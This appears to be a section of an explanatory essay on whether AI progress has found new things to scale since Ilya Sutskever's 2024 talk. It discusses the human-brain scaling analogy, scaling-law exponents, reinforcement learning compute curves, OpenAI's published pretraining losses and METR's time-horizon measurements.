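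Shulman told Patel that a "brute force story" explains much of what sets humans apart. Our brains are more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which he likened to a larger model, and our childhoods are longer, which he likened to more training. Gwern Branwen made a similar comparison in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that powerful neural networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

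Shulman offered an explanation for why other animals haven't used scale too, if it works so well. Suppose the members of a small mammal species have an even chance of dying every three months. If their childhood lengthens from three months to thirty, only about one in a thousand will live to use what it has learned. Engineers don't face this penalty, because the cost of training an AI for longer rises roughly in proportion to the training time.

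One prominent figure supporting the case for scale is that the human brain is only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of our body mass. Miller and colleagues object that the analysis treated related species as independent and included humans among the species used to fit the line. An extreme point pulls the line toward itself and so looks less extreme. Their own method avoids both faults and gives an excess of 238%. However, their criticism is about brain size relative to the body and does not apply to neuron counts. A brain can be very large for its body and still contain as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. They also found that the human neocortex is not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain, which agrees with the scaled-up view.

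Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, attacks the scaled-up view more directly and calls the steps between rodent, primate and human intelligence "not parametric but architectural". Neurons pass electrical signals through pores called ion channels. Of ten mammal species compared, all but humans follow a common rule for the number of channels in a given volume of cortex. Wack argues that human neurons have fewer channels, which saves energy for long-range connections. If that made human intelligence possible, evolutionary history supports searching for new designs, which is closer to Sutskever's hope. But this difference may not have caused human intelligence.

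Shulman told Yudkowsky that the brute-force account was "not cleanly and conclusively shown", though he leaned toward it. He told Patel that brain size and cognitive ability correlate at only 0.25 to 0.3 among living people. He also said culture played a large part. Larger connected populations seem to have developed technology faster, while the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques. Clark, commenting on the talk, said that human brains stopped growing but people kept getting cognitively stronger, and that agents and tools might do the same for language models. The slide plots only brain mass against body mass, so it doesn't show the effects of culture or tools.

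## Whether AI has found something else to scale since the talk

In the two years after the talk, AI companies put far more computation into reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, and their models improved a great deal. This fits Sutskever's suggestion that the field would find something else to scale, although both methods were already in use when he spoke. Pretraining did not end, and at OpenAI it improved much faster in 2026 than in the previous three years.

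### Three meanings of a new slope

Sutskever didn't say what a different slope would be in AI. It could be a better exponent, a lower cost or a new input. The difference between these is clear in the scaling law for pretraining, loss = *k* × *C*^−*α*, where *C* is compute. (A fuller version adds a constant for the part of text that no model could predict.) In a 2020 paper that made such laws famous, Jared Kaplan and colleagues put *α* at about 0.05. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%.

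A better exponent means a larger *α*. When *α* is 0.06, each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by 13%, so the advantage over a smaller exponent grows with scale. A larger *α* is the closest match to a steeper line on Sutskever's graph.

A recipe that reaches the same loss with less compute reduces *k*, which changes the intercept, and leaves *α* unchanged. If the recipe needs only a quarter of the compute, the loss is 7% lower at every scale.

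These two changes are hard to tell apart without data from very different scales. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the higher exponent and the fourfold saving both bring the loss to 66% of its original value. After a millionfold increase, the higher exponent brings it to 44% and the fourfold saving brings it to 47%.

A new input is something that the formula leaves out, such as compute that developers spend after pretraining is over.

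There is good evidence that training a model to a given level of performance now takes less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and text collections from different years and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only up to 10^19 operations, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model.

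Some efficiency gains also grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain grew smoothly between those points, it would raise an exponent of 0.05 to about 0.056. So a better exponent in pretraining is possible, but showing one would require plotting loss against compute for old and new recipes, and the leading companies rarely publish such data.

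### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The clearest change since 2024 is the use of new inputs, as in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model gets a problem, such as a piece of mathematics or a program to fix, and writes its own attempt instead of learning from existing text. A checker then grades the result. Sutskever explained to Patel that the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it reaches a solution, and that the final score is the training signal for every step. The method needs problems with answers that a computer can check, but it doesn't need more human writing.

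Inference-time compute does not change the model, and the developer pays for it with every question. Reinforcement learning complements it by teaching the model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

OpenAI's o1, released three months before the talk, combined reinforcement learning with more time to reason. OpenAI published graphs in which the model's score on a mathematics exam rose as either increased. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the compute. Because Sutskever named o1 in the talk, its successors can show whether an approach he listed kept working at larger scale, but they don't count as a discovery he foresaw.

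*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied how performance depends on reinforcement-learning compute. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team trained the model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it 16 times on each of 1,000 problems kept out of training and recorded the share it got right.

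A power law fitted the results poorly. An S-shaped curve was more reliable:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of correct attempts, *R*₀ is its starting value, and *A* is the ceiling on *R*. *C* is now the compute for reinforcement learning, and *C*_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model has made 91% of that gain at ten times *C*_mid and 99% at a hundred times. After that, more compute adds almost nothing, whereas under a power law each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the loss.

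Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into one recipe, which had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. Some ceiling is unavoidable because no model can get more than 100% right, but this one was far below that.

However, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Model size mattered most, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these experiments. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Reinforcement learning is therefore a new input with its own predictable curve, but the curve flattens, and a stronger pretrained model is one way to raise it.

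Comparisons between finished models suggest how much the new inputs contributed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, compared that loss with an index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

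| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of the extra reasoning time o3 also uses. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but scores below both reasoning models. That comparison may understate the benefit of pretraining, because OpenAI probably had not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively (Redwood Research, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, 2025).

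Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gave a broader estimate in November 2026, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result is right, about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov was unsure whether it would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

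### Pretraining after the forecast

Through 2025, Sutskever's forecast that pretraining would end looked fairly accurate, at least at OpenAI. Redwood Research described reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing returns. According to most of those reports, the cause was a shortage of good text, but the public evidence was also consistent with low returns even from good text.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, averaged over all of them. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

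GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 despite coming out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training.

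Then pretraining loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own code, so a model that trained on more code might do better without improving as much on other text. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape was an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubted that.

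If the acceleration is real, it may partly reflect earlier trouble at one company. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the fast decline in loss reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last. Kaplan's post shows pretraining loss falling over time at Anthropic too. Each company measures loss on its own code, so one can compare how fast the loss falls but not how low it is.

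The OpenAI graph plots these losses against release dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the exponent changed. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, the improvement could be due to more compute, better data, a more efficient recipe or a better exponent.

Sutskever's forecast has not come true so far. A defender could cite his words "as we know it" and say that the 2026 recipes already differ from those he had in mind. Human text is still finite, and his argument from it may yet prove right. But the stronger reading, that better pretraining had stopped producing gains, does not fit OpenAI's results in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data.

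### Faster progress over time

Overall progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its capability index had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The timing roughly matches the shift to reinforcement learning, but the estimated change came five months before o1.

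METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months, possibly faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months.

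Both figures relate performance to time, so neither is a scaling law. The hominin line also partly records change over time. During those months developers increased several kinds of compute and improved their data, algorithms and tools. Suppose task length rose tenfold in a year. If developers quadrupled their compute that year, task length would have risen with the 1.7 power of compute. If they increased it thirtyfold, the exponent would be only 0.7.

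Some of the speed may come from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning in its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. A developer starting from that level can increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it matches the compute used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget.

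Progress was also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

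### Sutskever's "age of research"

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research, in which people tried many ideas. The years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling, when companies could invest in pretraining and know that they would get something for their money. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

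At least at first, Sutskever counted reinforcement learning as a change of regime. He said the field had already moved "from one type of scaling to a different type of scaling", which is very close to what he had said about the hominins. He had also heard that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though the only source he gave was posts on Twitter.

A moment later he said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the attempts are long and the model learns relatively little from each, and he wondered whether researchers could use that compute more productively. He suggested a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, so the model doesn't have to wait for the final grade. He expected this to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thought researchers could get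 the same results more slowly without it. By that description, a value function would reduce the compute reinforcement learning needs without adding a new input.

His main complaint was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". Pretraining had improved them at nearly everything, but in reinforcement learning someone has to choose the tasks. He suspected that companies often chose tasks resembling the benchmarks they wanted to do well on. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

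By then, Sutskever was hoping to find a way of learning as efficient and reliable as a person's. He said he had ideas for achieving this but could not discuss them freely. Reinforcement learning does not meet that standard. His 2024 suggestion was much less demanding, since it required only that something besides pretraining could scale. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have met that lower standard, though each has limits and both build on the pretraining he expected to end.
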